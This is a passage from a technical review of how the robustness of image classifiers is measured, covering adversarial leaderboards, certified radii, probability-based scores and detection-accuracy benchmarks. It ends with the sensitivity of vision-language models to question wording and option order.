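|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training on adversarial examples (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| First place (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, second place (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |

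The top-ranked network is very large, and its training included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first.

The last column is included because developers can fit a defence to AutoAttack, as the MNIST network fitted the older search. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defences. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, would rank first by AutoAttack alone, but a different attack moves it to second. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench shows its accuracy dropping from 44.78% to 42.25%, which also moves it from first to second. Four published defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have an accuracy of 1.35% or less.

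The leading score of 73.71% is also an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it, and it applies to only one limit on the size of the change. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) used AutoAttack to rank CIFAR-10 networks at $L_2$ limits of 0.3 and 0.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, so a few networks switch places when the limit changes.

Most defended networks are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 entries from RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a related design. The defended networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both at 8 steps per pixel value, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4 steps. Bunzel used a related design for about half of the entries because nobody had published the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design.

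For the best networks, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which undefended network they are compared with. The leader on CIFAR-10 is 5.8 points below the best undefended accuracy on record, 99.5%, but only 1.1 points below the much smaller undefended network on the leaderboard. Neither figure compares the leader with the same design trained in the ordinary way on the same images, which would be the most useful comparison.

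### Proofs for individual images

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that a network correctly classifies every image within a given distance of the original or finds one that it gets wrong. Bosman and colleagues used such programs to estimate the largest safe distance for each image. They try a larger distance after a proof and a smaller one after an error. If the verifier proves that there is no error within 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, but finds one within 0.005, the largest safe distance lies between the two, and they record 0.003.

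They did this for 12 networks that classify MNIST digits, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network got wrong from the start. The safe distances varied widely between images, so a score published at a single limit can hide that two networks rank differently at another. On the training images, one network was provably right for 100% of them at a limit of 0.012, or about 3 steps out of 255, and another for 93%. At a limit of 0.04, or about 10 steps, the figures were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second.

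An image that is fragile for one network may not be fragile for another, so an evaluator can't use one list of fragile images for every network. The rank correlation between two networks' safe distances averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for one pair it was only 0.13.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the distances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could let evaluators estimate a network's robustness from fewer images. But with at most 100 images per network, the test can easily miss a poor fit among the smallest distances, which matter most for safety. For most of the networks that the researchers trained on adversarial examples, the distances did not fit a log-normal distribution.

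The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With two queries running at once, one image took an average of 3.5 hours of processor time, even for small networks that classify digits. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so many queries ran out of time or memory that the results were unreliable. Bosman and colleagues say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

### Proofs from a noisy vote

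Randomised smoothing gets around this limit by turning the network into a vote. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has a probability $p$ of more than one half, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an $L_2$ distance of

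$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula assumes the worst arrangement of labels, in which every noisy copy with a different label lies beyond a flat boundary at distance $R$. Moving the picture a distance $r$ straight towards that boundary lowers the winning label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 to 50%, where another label could win.

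The guaranteed distance of 0.64 is small compared with the noise, which typically moves a picture by about 28. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 3 steps out of 255. To guarantee its answer against such slight changes, the network has to recognise very noisy pictures, which usually makes it less accurate.

The evaluator must also estimate $p$ from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that $p$ is above about 0.88, which reduces the radius to about 0.6. Because of this sampling, the proof has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the vote, not to the network's answer to a single picture.

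### Measuring the typical change

Random changes can also serve as a test in themselves. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, call anything that alters a picture but not its correct label a nuisance, such as a shift in pose, lighting or an object in the way. The evaluator first decides how likely each nuisance is. If $T_\theta x$ is picture $x$ after nuisance $\theta$, and $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class, the score is the average

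$$E_x\,E_\theta\left[\,p_y(T_\theta x)\,\right]$$

A score of 0.68 could mean that the network has 68% confidence in the correct label for every picture, or that it has 100% confidence in the correct label for 68% of the pictures and 0% for the rest.

On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard found that the same training method can affect this score and clean accuracy differently. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut one network's clean error from 1.26% to 0.88% but left its score under mild geometric distortion at 0.90. Slightly shifting a tenth of the training images gave a clean error of 1.04% and a score of 0.93 under mild distortion, and raised the score under severe distortion from 0.30 to 0.44.

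They also tested four ImageNet networks by bending 200 photographs in 100 ways each. The shallowest network scored 0.62 and the others 0.67 or 0.68, which they take as evidence that depth helps. To be within $t$ of the true score with probability $1-\delta$, an evaluator needs at most

$$M = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

photographs. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738. With 200, the guaranteed margin is about 0.10, larger than the gap between the networks. Fawzi and Frossard claim a much smaller margin when the distortions don't depend on the photograph, because they then count all 20,000 distorted pictures. That can't hold in general, because a million distortions of one photograph would tell us nothing about the others. Testing all four networks on the same photographs would make the comparison firmer than the margin suggests.

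A network with a good average score can still make errors that people would find absurd. The best MNIST network scored 0.96 under mild distortion, but when Fawzi and Frossard searched for plausible distortions that left it with low confidence, they found easily readable digits that it misread. They used the same search on VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photograph, by covering parts of each face with up to three black rectangles. Fairly small rectangles could change the name, often when one covered the nose, and in one case the network misidentified the actor Daniel Craig as the actress Anna Gunn. They did not calculate an average score for faces, so these examples do not show how common such errors are.

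### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 random changes to one image and the network classifies every result correctly. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of this is $(1-q)^{3000}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If a network classifies an image correctly under all of about 3,000 random changes, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.1% of such changes. When no trial fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. It applies only to changes drawn in the same way, and if an evaluator tests many images, some with a higher failure rate will pass by luck.

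The result is almost no evidence about the worst case. If every pixel value moves at random by up to 8 steps in either direction, each has a 1/4 chance of rising by more than 4. A network that errs only when 20 particular values all rise that much would therefore err with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, or about one in a trillion. Random trials would almost never find this error, although it lies within the permitted distance, while a search that uses the network's internal calculations might find it quickly. This is why the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* could withstand nearly all random noise but no adversarial attack.

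If 3,000 trials with Gaussian noise all give the same label, they support a worst-case claim about the smoothed classifier, which returns the network's most common label under that noise. If the label's probability $p$ is at least 0.999 and $\sigma = 0.5$, no change with an $L_2$ norm below about 1.5 alters the smoothed classifier's output. The original network could still make an error much closer to the image, because a rare error hardly affects which label is most common.

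Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use noise to limit the average error over a whole data set. For classifiers, their error $E$ is 0 when the network is certain and right, and 1 when it is certain and wrong. They add noise to the data many times and find the level that the average error stays below 95% of the time:

$$\theta = \min\{\,t : P(E \le t) \ge 0.95\,\}$$

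On 1,000 MNIST digits, the average error without noise was 0.0137. The limit $\theta$ reached twice that when the noise on every pixel value was about 15% of that value's normal spread. When each value had a one in four chance of being changed, $\theta$ reached the same level at about 46% noise. A rise of 0.0137 over 1,000 digits could come from 14 confident mistakes or from a slight loss of confidence on hundreds of digits, so $\theta$ doesn't show how often the network fails on any one image.

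Levene and Harris also rank five data sets by the shape of the curve of error against noise. They first rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the increase. The unscaled curves are a better guide, because rescaling makes a small data set on cancer deaths come out as the most robust, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other's.

### An estimate for all pictures

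Pointwise robustness describes one image, and its average over a test set depends on which images the set contains. Li, Chen and Ho show that the choice of images affects how networks rank even in large samples. When they ranked ImageNet networks by robustness to AutoAttack on 10,000 random images, the rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images averaged about 0.91.

Their GREAT Score uses a generative model, a program that produces new pictures resembling its training data, as a stand-in for the whole population of pictures. For each generated picture, the score depends on how far the probability of the true class $c$ exceeds that of its nearest rival:

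$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\left\{f_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x),\; 0\right\}$$

If the network gives the right class a probability of 90% and the next most likely class 5%, the picture scores about 1.25 × 0.85, or 1.07. A misclassified picture scores 0. The GREAT Score is the average over the generated pictures. It needs only one network output per picture, which made it roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

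Li, Chen and Ho present $g(x)$ as a proven lower bound on the $L_2$ distance to the nearest error. In a check on 20 generated pictures, it was below the distance an attack found. But the network's output for one picture can't rule out an error close by. A network could give the right class a probability of 99% and its rival 1%, for a $g(x)$ score of 1.23, and still make an error at a distance of 0.1. The score also depends on the formula that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. Adjusting that formula, which they call calibration, raised one network's score from 0.112 to 0.909 without changing any of its answers or the true distance to the nearest error.

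The score is more useful as a quick way to rank networks. For 17 CIFAR-10 networks, its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66, rising to 0.90 after calibration. But calibration requires running an attack, because it chooses the setting that agrees best with the attack's results. The generated pictures were also easier than real ones. Under AutoAttack, all 17 networks were 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate on them than on the real test set.

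Because the method needs only a network's outputs, Li, Chen and Ho could apply it to six commercial face analysis services. They tested gender classification on synthetic faces, not face recognition. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. An attack on one of them, DeepFace, showed the same pattern, leaving 65.8% of its answers right for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without. The "true" genders came from another classifier, so some of the lower scores may reflect its errors.

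### Changes that pixel distance does not describe

Like rotation, other harmless changes can exceed the pixel limits in RobustBench. Brightening a photograph by 10 steps changes every pixel by more than the limit of 8, and adding glasses to a face completely changes a small number of pixels. A network at the top of the leaderboard may therefore do badly on these changes, or on blur and fog.

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) sets separate limits for eight kinds of change. Two are measured by pixel distance, and the others are glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For example, glasses might cover at most 5% of the image. The systems perform verification (1:1), which means they decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the tests alter only one of the two.

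Attacking every new system with each kind of change would take a long time, so Zhang and Sun built RobFace, a fixed set of altered faces. This works because a change that misleads one system often misleads others. For glasses, they made about 600,000 altered pairs from 6,000 originals, then selected 2,334 on which the scores of five face recognition systems correlated with those from full attacks. An evaluator can test another system by running it on the selected pairs and counting the correct decisions, which is more than 200 times faster than a full attack. A secret random number can produce a different selection, making it harder for developers to train a system on the test.

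Across nine systems, the correlation between RobFace scores and full attacks ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, lighting, age and pose. Most of those systems were used to build the test. Zhang and Sun report an average correlation of 0.95 for three systems not used in the selection, but three pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.95 about one time in ten. Even with a correlation of 0.99 for lighting, RobFace's scores differed visibly from those of the attacks. It still ranked the systems correctly, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to estimating how often one will fail.

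One of the nine systems was among the most robust to changes in pose and the least robust to glasses. A buyer whose users wear glasses could not see this from an average over the eight kinds of change.

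## Two proposals for a single robustness score

An evaluator who wants a single robustness score must decide how to combine results from different tests. Two researchers have proposed very different scores. Kenric Nelson, an engineer then at Boston University and Raytheon, averages the probabilities that a classifier gives to the correct classes of ordinary test images. Michael Spratling, of the University of Luxembourg, counts correct decisions on five kinds of image, including images of things the network was not trained to classify.

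### Averaging the probability of the correct class

Suppose a classifier gives the correct classes of $N$ images the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Their generalised mean with power $r$ is

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The lower the power, the more the small probabilities count. At $r=0$ the formula breaks down, and its limit, the geometric mean $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$, takes its place. Nelson and two colleagues applied these means to forecasts in *A risk profile for information fusion algorithms* (2011), and Nelson (2016), in *Reduced perplexity*, recommends three of them:

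- decisiveness, the ordinary average ($r=1$)
- accuracy, the geometric mean ($r=0$)
- robustness, the mean with $r=-2/3$

Nelson's "accuracy" is the geometric mean of the $p_i$, not the share of images classified correctly. It equals $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the log loss, the average of $-\ln p_i$, which developers usually train classifiers to minimise. The geometric mean and the log loss therefore rank networks in the same order.

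| Probabilities of the correct class | Decisiveness | Geometric mean | −2/3 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the first network, 0.9 to the power −2/3 is 1.07, and 0.01 to the same power is 21.5. The average over the four images is 6.19, and raising that to the power −3/2 gives a score of 0.06. The one confident error therefore determines nearly the whole score. The first network scores higher than the second on decisiveness, even though it classifies only three of the four images correctly and the second classifies all four correctly.

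*Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* (George, Barrera and Nelson, 2020) calculated the three means for AlexNet and the newer DenseNet, using ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| | AlexNet, signs | DenseNet, signs | AlexNet, ImageNet | DenseNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share classified correctly | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.568 | 0.687 |
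| Decisiveness | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.465 | 0.607 |
| Geometric mean | 0.913 | 0.831 | 0.063 | 0.148 |
| −2/3 mean | 0.603 | 0.437 | 0.054 | 0.085 |

AlexNet leads in every row for traffic signs and DenseNet in every row for ImageNet, so the −2/3 mean did not change either ranking. However, it widened the gap on traffic signs, where the two networks differ by only 2.6 percentage points in the share classified correctly.

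The ImageNet figures can't all be right. No probability exceeds 1, so for AlexNet's probabilities to have an average of 0.465 and a geometric mean of 0.063, many of them must be close to zero. Their −2/3 mean would then be below about 0.015, but the published value is 0.054. The traffic sign figures don't have this problem.

### One probability of zero

If a network gives the correct class a probability of zero on even one image, the geometric mean and the −2/3 mean are both zero for the whole test. For this reason, a model in one of Nelson's simulations had a geometric mean of zero even though it classified 75% of cases correctly. In *Assessing Probabilistic Inference by Comparing the Generalized Mean*, Nelson (2017) therefore recommends setting a lower limit on the probabilities, and George and colleagues raised every probability below 0.005 to 0.005.

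The choice of limit has a large effect on the −2/3 mean. DenseNet's mean on traffic signs was 0.708 with a limit of 0.05, 0.509 with 0.01, 0.255 with 0.001 and 0.019 with no limit, while its decisiveness stayed at 0.938. With a limit of 0.05, DenseNet would appear more robust than AlexNet did with 0.005. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same limit.

### Why minus two thirds

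Nelson derives the power from a theory of distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. The theory links the power to a number $\kappa$ that describes the tails:

$$r = \frac{-\alpha\kappa}{1+d\kappa}$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the family of curves and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Nelson sets $\alpha=2$ and $d=1$, so decisiveness ($r=1$) corresponds to $\kappa=-1/3$. In the theory, every $\kappa$ has a counterpart, $-\kappa/(1+d\kappa)$, which is 1/2 in this case. Substituting 1/2 for $\kappa$ in the formula gives $r=-2/3$.

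The same steps give −1/2 if $\alpha=1$ or if there are two dimensions, and the first network in the example would then score 0.09 instead of 0.06. The derivation doesn't depend on anything about images or how serious a mistake is, so −2/3 is best treated as a convention.

Another drawback, which Nelson acknowledges, is that the score is not "proper" for any power other than zero. Under a proper score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probabilities. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and is right on 90% of a large set of similar images. It gets the highest −2/3 mean by reporting a confidence of 79%, and the highest decisiveness by reporting 100%. Only the geometric mean is highest at 90%. Training a network to maximise the −2/3 mean would therefore make it too cautious.

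### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, George and colleagues sorted the probabilities into groups of similar size and value, found the share of correct predictions in each group, and took the same three means of those shares. They then divided the gap between decisiveness and the −2/3 mean for the measured shares by the same gap for the network's own probabilities. For AlexNet on traffic signs this is

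$$\frac{0.962-0.679}{0.973-0.603} = 0.76$$

A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence, because the network's stated probabilities are more spread out than its track record justifies. The four classifiers' ratios ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, and George and colleagues concluded that all four were slightly overconfident.

Calibration alone does not make a network useful. A network that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% on every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell them apart. Poor calibration can also lower the −2/3 mean of a network that classifies well. If the first network in the example has only two classes and we halve its raw scores before the softmax step, its probabilities of 0.9 fall to 0.75 and those of 0.01 rise to 0.09. The −2/3 mean rises from 0.06 to 0.32, although every predicted label stays the same.

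### A robustness score without altered images

George and colleagues write that the −2/3 mean assesses how well a classifier handles severe errors, "such as events not included in the training". But they calculated it on ordinary validation images from classes the networks had learned, so it measured how well the networks avoided confident errors on familiar data.

This penalty can still reveal a problem that accuracy does not show. Nelson simulated a task with two classes and ten measurements per case, and fitted bell curves to the measurements from only 25 samples. With more than six measurements, accuracy did not rise above 84%, the geometric mean declined from its peak of 0.63, and the −2/3 mean fell to zero. A model with heavier tails, which is less certain about unusual cases, got 86% right with all ten measurements and had a geometric mean of 0.69. The test cases came from the same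 source as the training samples, so the low −2/3 mean reflected too little training data, not changed inputs.

The label "robustness" can also mislead when the probabilities are for whole images. In *Coupled VAE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2019) applied the three means to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. On unaltered MNIST digits they found a geometric mean of $10^{-37}$ and a −2/3 mean of $10^{-77}$, which they interpret as poor robustness. But each image has 784 pixels, so a probability of $10^{-37}$ for the whole image is equivalent to about 0.90 per pixel.

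Other scores do compare results before and after a change. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes one that divides accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy. An evaluator could likewise calculate the −2/3 mean for clean images and again for the same images in fog. Comparing the two values would measure robustness to fog, as Levene and Harris use an average error to measure robustness to noise.

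### One measure for known and unknown classes

An ordinary classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten labels to any picture, even one of random dots, unless it can decline to answer. It usually declines when its confidence is below a threshold. In *A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers*, Spratling (2025) objects that researchers report accuracy for known classes and a separate measure for rejecting unknown ones, so a network could do well on the second while giving random labels to everything it accepts.

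Spratling adapts a measure from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. It counts a decision as correct if the network accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image that it would have labelled wrongly. The detection accuracy rate is the share of correct decisions:

$$\mathrm{DAR} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{TN}}{\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{TN}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

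TP is the number of images the network accepts and labels correctly, and FP is the number it accepts and labels wrongly. TN is the number of images it rejects that it would have labeled wrongly, and FN is the number it rejects that it would have labeled correctly. If an image belongs to no known class, every label is wrong, so the network has to reject it.

Suppose a network would label 80 of 100 photographs correctly. It accepts 76 of those 80 and rejects 12 of the 20 it would get wrong. Its clean accuracy without a threshold is 80%, but its DAR is 88%.

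Zhu and colleagues had argued that a network should reject images it misclassifies, even when they belong to known classes. Earlier tests treated every image of a known class as one to accept, which could reverse the ranking of rejection methods. Using a ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues compared rejection by low confidence with a newer method called GradNorm, at thresholds that accepted 95% of the known images. When every image of a known class counted as known, the share of unknown images accepted was 27.5 percentage points higher with rejection by low confidence than with GradNorm. When only correctly classified images counted as known, it was 16.6 points lower.

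In Spratling's benchmark, the threshold is the confidence that 95% of the correctly classified clean images reach, and the same threshold applies to all five kinds of test image:

- clean images from the standard test set
- corrupted images, such as those in ImageNet-C
- adversarial images, made with AutoAttack under an $L_\infty$ and an $L_2$ limit
- images of unknown classes, from three other collections (for CIFAR-10 these are textures, house numbers and CIFAR-100)
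- unrecognisable images, consisting of random dots, random blobs, photographs with their pixels shuffled, and photographs scrambled in another way

The overall score is the plain average of the five DARs, so each kind of image has a weight of 20%.

### What Spratling found

Spratling first trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in five ways. PixMix repeatedly mixes each training image with altered copies of itself or with fractal patterns, and RegMixup blends pairs of training images. The figures are DARs in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

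| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| With noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| On adversarial examples | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

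Training on adversarial examples made the network much more resistant to attacks but much worse at rejecting meaningless pictures. A test of adversarial accuracy alone would not measure the second effect. PixMix's 99.7% may be partly due to fractals resembling the unrecognisable images, just as some augmentations resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Spratling then tested 16 networks from the upper ranks of RobustBench. These are five of them:

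| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench leader for $L_\infty$ | 92.0 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_2$ attacks | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, top network for $L_\infty$ | 80.4 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 76.0 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
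| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 79.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

The top CIFAR-100 network accepts and labels about 94% of the unrecognisable images, so someone could fool it with random patterns, without an attack program. The small ResNet-18 trained with PixMix averaged 64.6% on CIFAR-100, more than any of the six leaderboard networks Spratling tested there. Spratling concludes that much of the effort spent on adversarial robustness may have been wasted. That conclusion is reasonable for a system that anyone can send pictures to, but too strong for one that only receives pictures of known objects.

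### What the two averages hide

Networks that behave quite differently can have the same −2/3 mean. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1 on 99% of images and 0.0001 on the rest scores 0.075, and so does one that gives it 0.075 on every image. Publishing all three means would distinguish these two networks, since their decisiveness is 0.99 and 0.075, but none of the means shows which images a network got wrong or what those images had in common.

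Spratling's average can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of image. PixMix has the best average of the five training methods, although its network makes the wrong decision on 94% of adversarial images. The DAR also counts both correct answers and justified refusals as successes. The network trained on adversarial examples classified about 54% of adversarial images correctly, averaged over the two limits, but its DAR on them is 68.6%, so at least 14 points of that score must come from refusing images it would have got wrong. People can still recognise the objects in those images, so a user might well regard a refusal as a failure. If the system passes refused images to a person, a refusal does far less harm than a wrong answer, but the DAR gives equal weight to wrongly rejecting an image and wrongly accepting one.

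The threshold also matters. When Spratling accepted 99% of the correctly classified clean images instead of 95%, the ordinary network's score on unknown classes fell from 74.6% to 39.0%. Its average fell from third of the five to last, though it was only a tiny margin behind fourth, while PixMix and RegMixup kept the first two places.

### Who wins under other weights

Spratling averages over kinds of image instead of over collections, because otherwise anyone could shift the result by adding more collections of one kind. The ranking still depends on which kinds are included and how much each counts. For example, XCiT-L12 has the highest average of the six leaderboard networks on CIFAR-100. Without the unrecognisable images, which are random patterns, it drops to third with 60.3%, behind two networks with 65.4% and 65.0% that had been fourth and fifth.

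Among the five versions of ResNet-18, PixMix leads when adversarial images count for less than about 35% of the total and the other kinds of image share the rest equally. Above that, the network trained on adversarial examples leads. If attackers can choose the kind of image, the lowest of a network's five scores is more relevant than its average. The network trained with noise ranks first by that measure, at 29.6%, but fourth by average.

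Some comparisons depend less on how the score is calculated. The network trained against $L_2$ attacks has both the highest average and the highest minimum of the six CIFAR-10 networks that Spratling tested. The RobustBench leader would overtake it only if adversarial images counted for more than about three quarters of the score.

An evaluator could base the weights on how often each kind of image occurs and how serious each mistake is, but both differ between applications such as a phone's photo album and a security checkpoint. Spratling publishes the five scores next to the average, so readers can recalculate the average with weights that suit their own use.

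## Repeated and reworded questions put to general-purpose models

The networks that Nelson and Spratling scored choose from a fixed list of classes and give the same answer each time they process the same picture. A general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini takes a picture and a written question, and answers in words. Its answer can depend on the wording of the question, the order of any options, and chance, so an evaluator has to account for these as well as the picture.

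A model's answers can vary by chance because it generates them one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is by dividing the model's raw scores before the softmax step turns them into probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "horse", the model answers "dog" 67% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "dog" approaches 100%. At a temperature of 1, two answers to the same question about the same unaltered picture would differ about half the time. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often answers change without any blur before attributing a changed answer to blur.

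Published comparisons sometimes mix these settings. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), three models each gave one answer per image, with random sampling turned off for Llama-4-Scout and a temperature of 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random variation has little effect on overall accuracy across thousands of images, but a single answer doesn't show whether Gemini would classify the same image correctly again.

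### Turning words into a class

An evaluator also has to decide which class a written answer stands for. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared several ways of doing this on 31,250 ImageNet photographs. They let the model answer freely and took the class whose name was closest in meaning, or they put all 1,000 class names in the question. With the full list, they either required an exact match or replaced an answer that wasn't on the list with the nearest name that was. These are the accuracies in per cent, using ImageNet's original labels:

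| Model | Free answer | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 when both answer freely but loses by more than 20 points when they must copy a name from a list. Both tests use the same pictures, so much of that loss has to do with following instructions.

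Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem, but their difficulty depends on which wrong answers are offered. When Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong answers with classes that another network tended to confuse with the correct class, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%.

### The same question in other words

Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers but barely change its accuracy. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reworded questions about breast X-rays without changing their meaning. On questions about tissue density, the model InternVL changed 37.6% of its answers, but its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Across models and questions, most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

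A wording that helps one model can harm another. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), the same change to a question about traffic raised accuracy by 21.0 points for Ovis2-1B and lowered it by 33.2 for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, both very small models. Averaged over all the tasks, rewording changed the small models' accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points and a much larger model's by 1.3.

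Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the list of options for seven models and found that 30 to 45% of answers changed on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, and 3.5 to 36% on other sets. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33% and left the ranking of models unchanged. Both results can be true because Zhang counted changed answers, while *VMMU* compared accuracies, where answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong.

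Newer models may be less sensitive to option order, though the evidence is thin. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with four versions of a prompt on two tasks, using 120 video clips for each. Rearranging the option letters changed accuracy by at most 3.3 points, which could be chance. Across all four versions, accuracy varied by 9.1 points on one task and 1.7 on the other.

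The format of a multiple-choice question, including its punctuation, can affect how models rank. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested 48 formats with the same meaning by combining four ways of labelling the options, four marks to put after the label and three ways of separating the options. The ranking of models varied between formats. An average over several wordings, published with its range, would therefore be more informative than a score from one format.

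### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds repetition and rewording into its score. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. About 58% include an image. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order of clauses or the look of the picture. Because a variant may have a different correct answer, the exam tests whether a model remains correct across a family rather than whether it repeats its answer.

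Each of 18 models answered every question six times. A family counts as solved if four tries at each of its four questions are all right, which makes 16 right answers. Instead of using only the first four tries, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be right. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are right, the family's score is

$$F = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

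Each question in a family contributes a factor of 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of these factors, so a model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 scores only 1/3. The final score is the average over the 136 families.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
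| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
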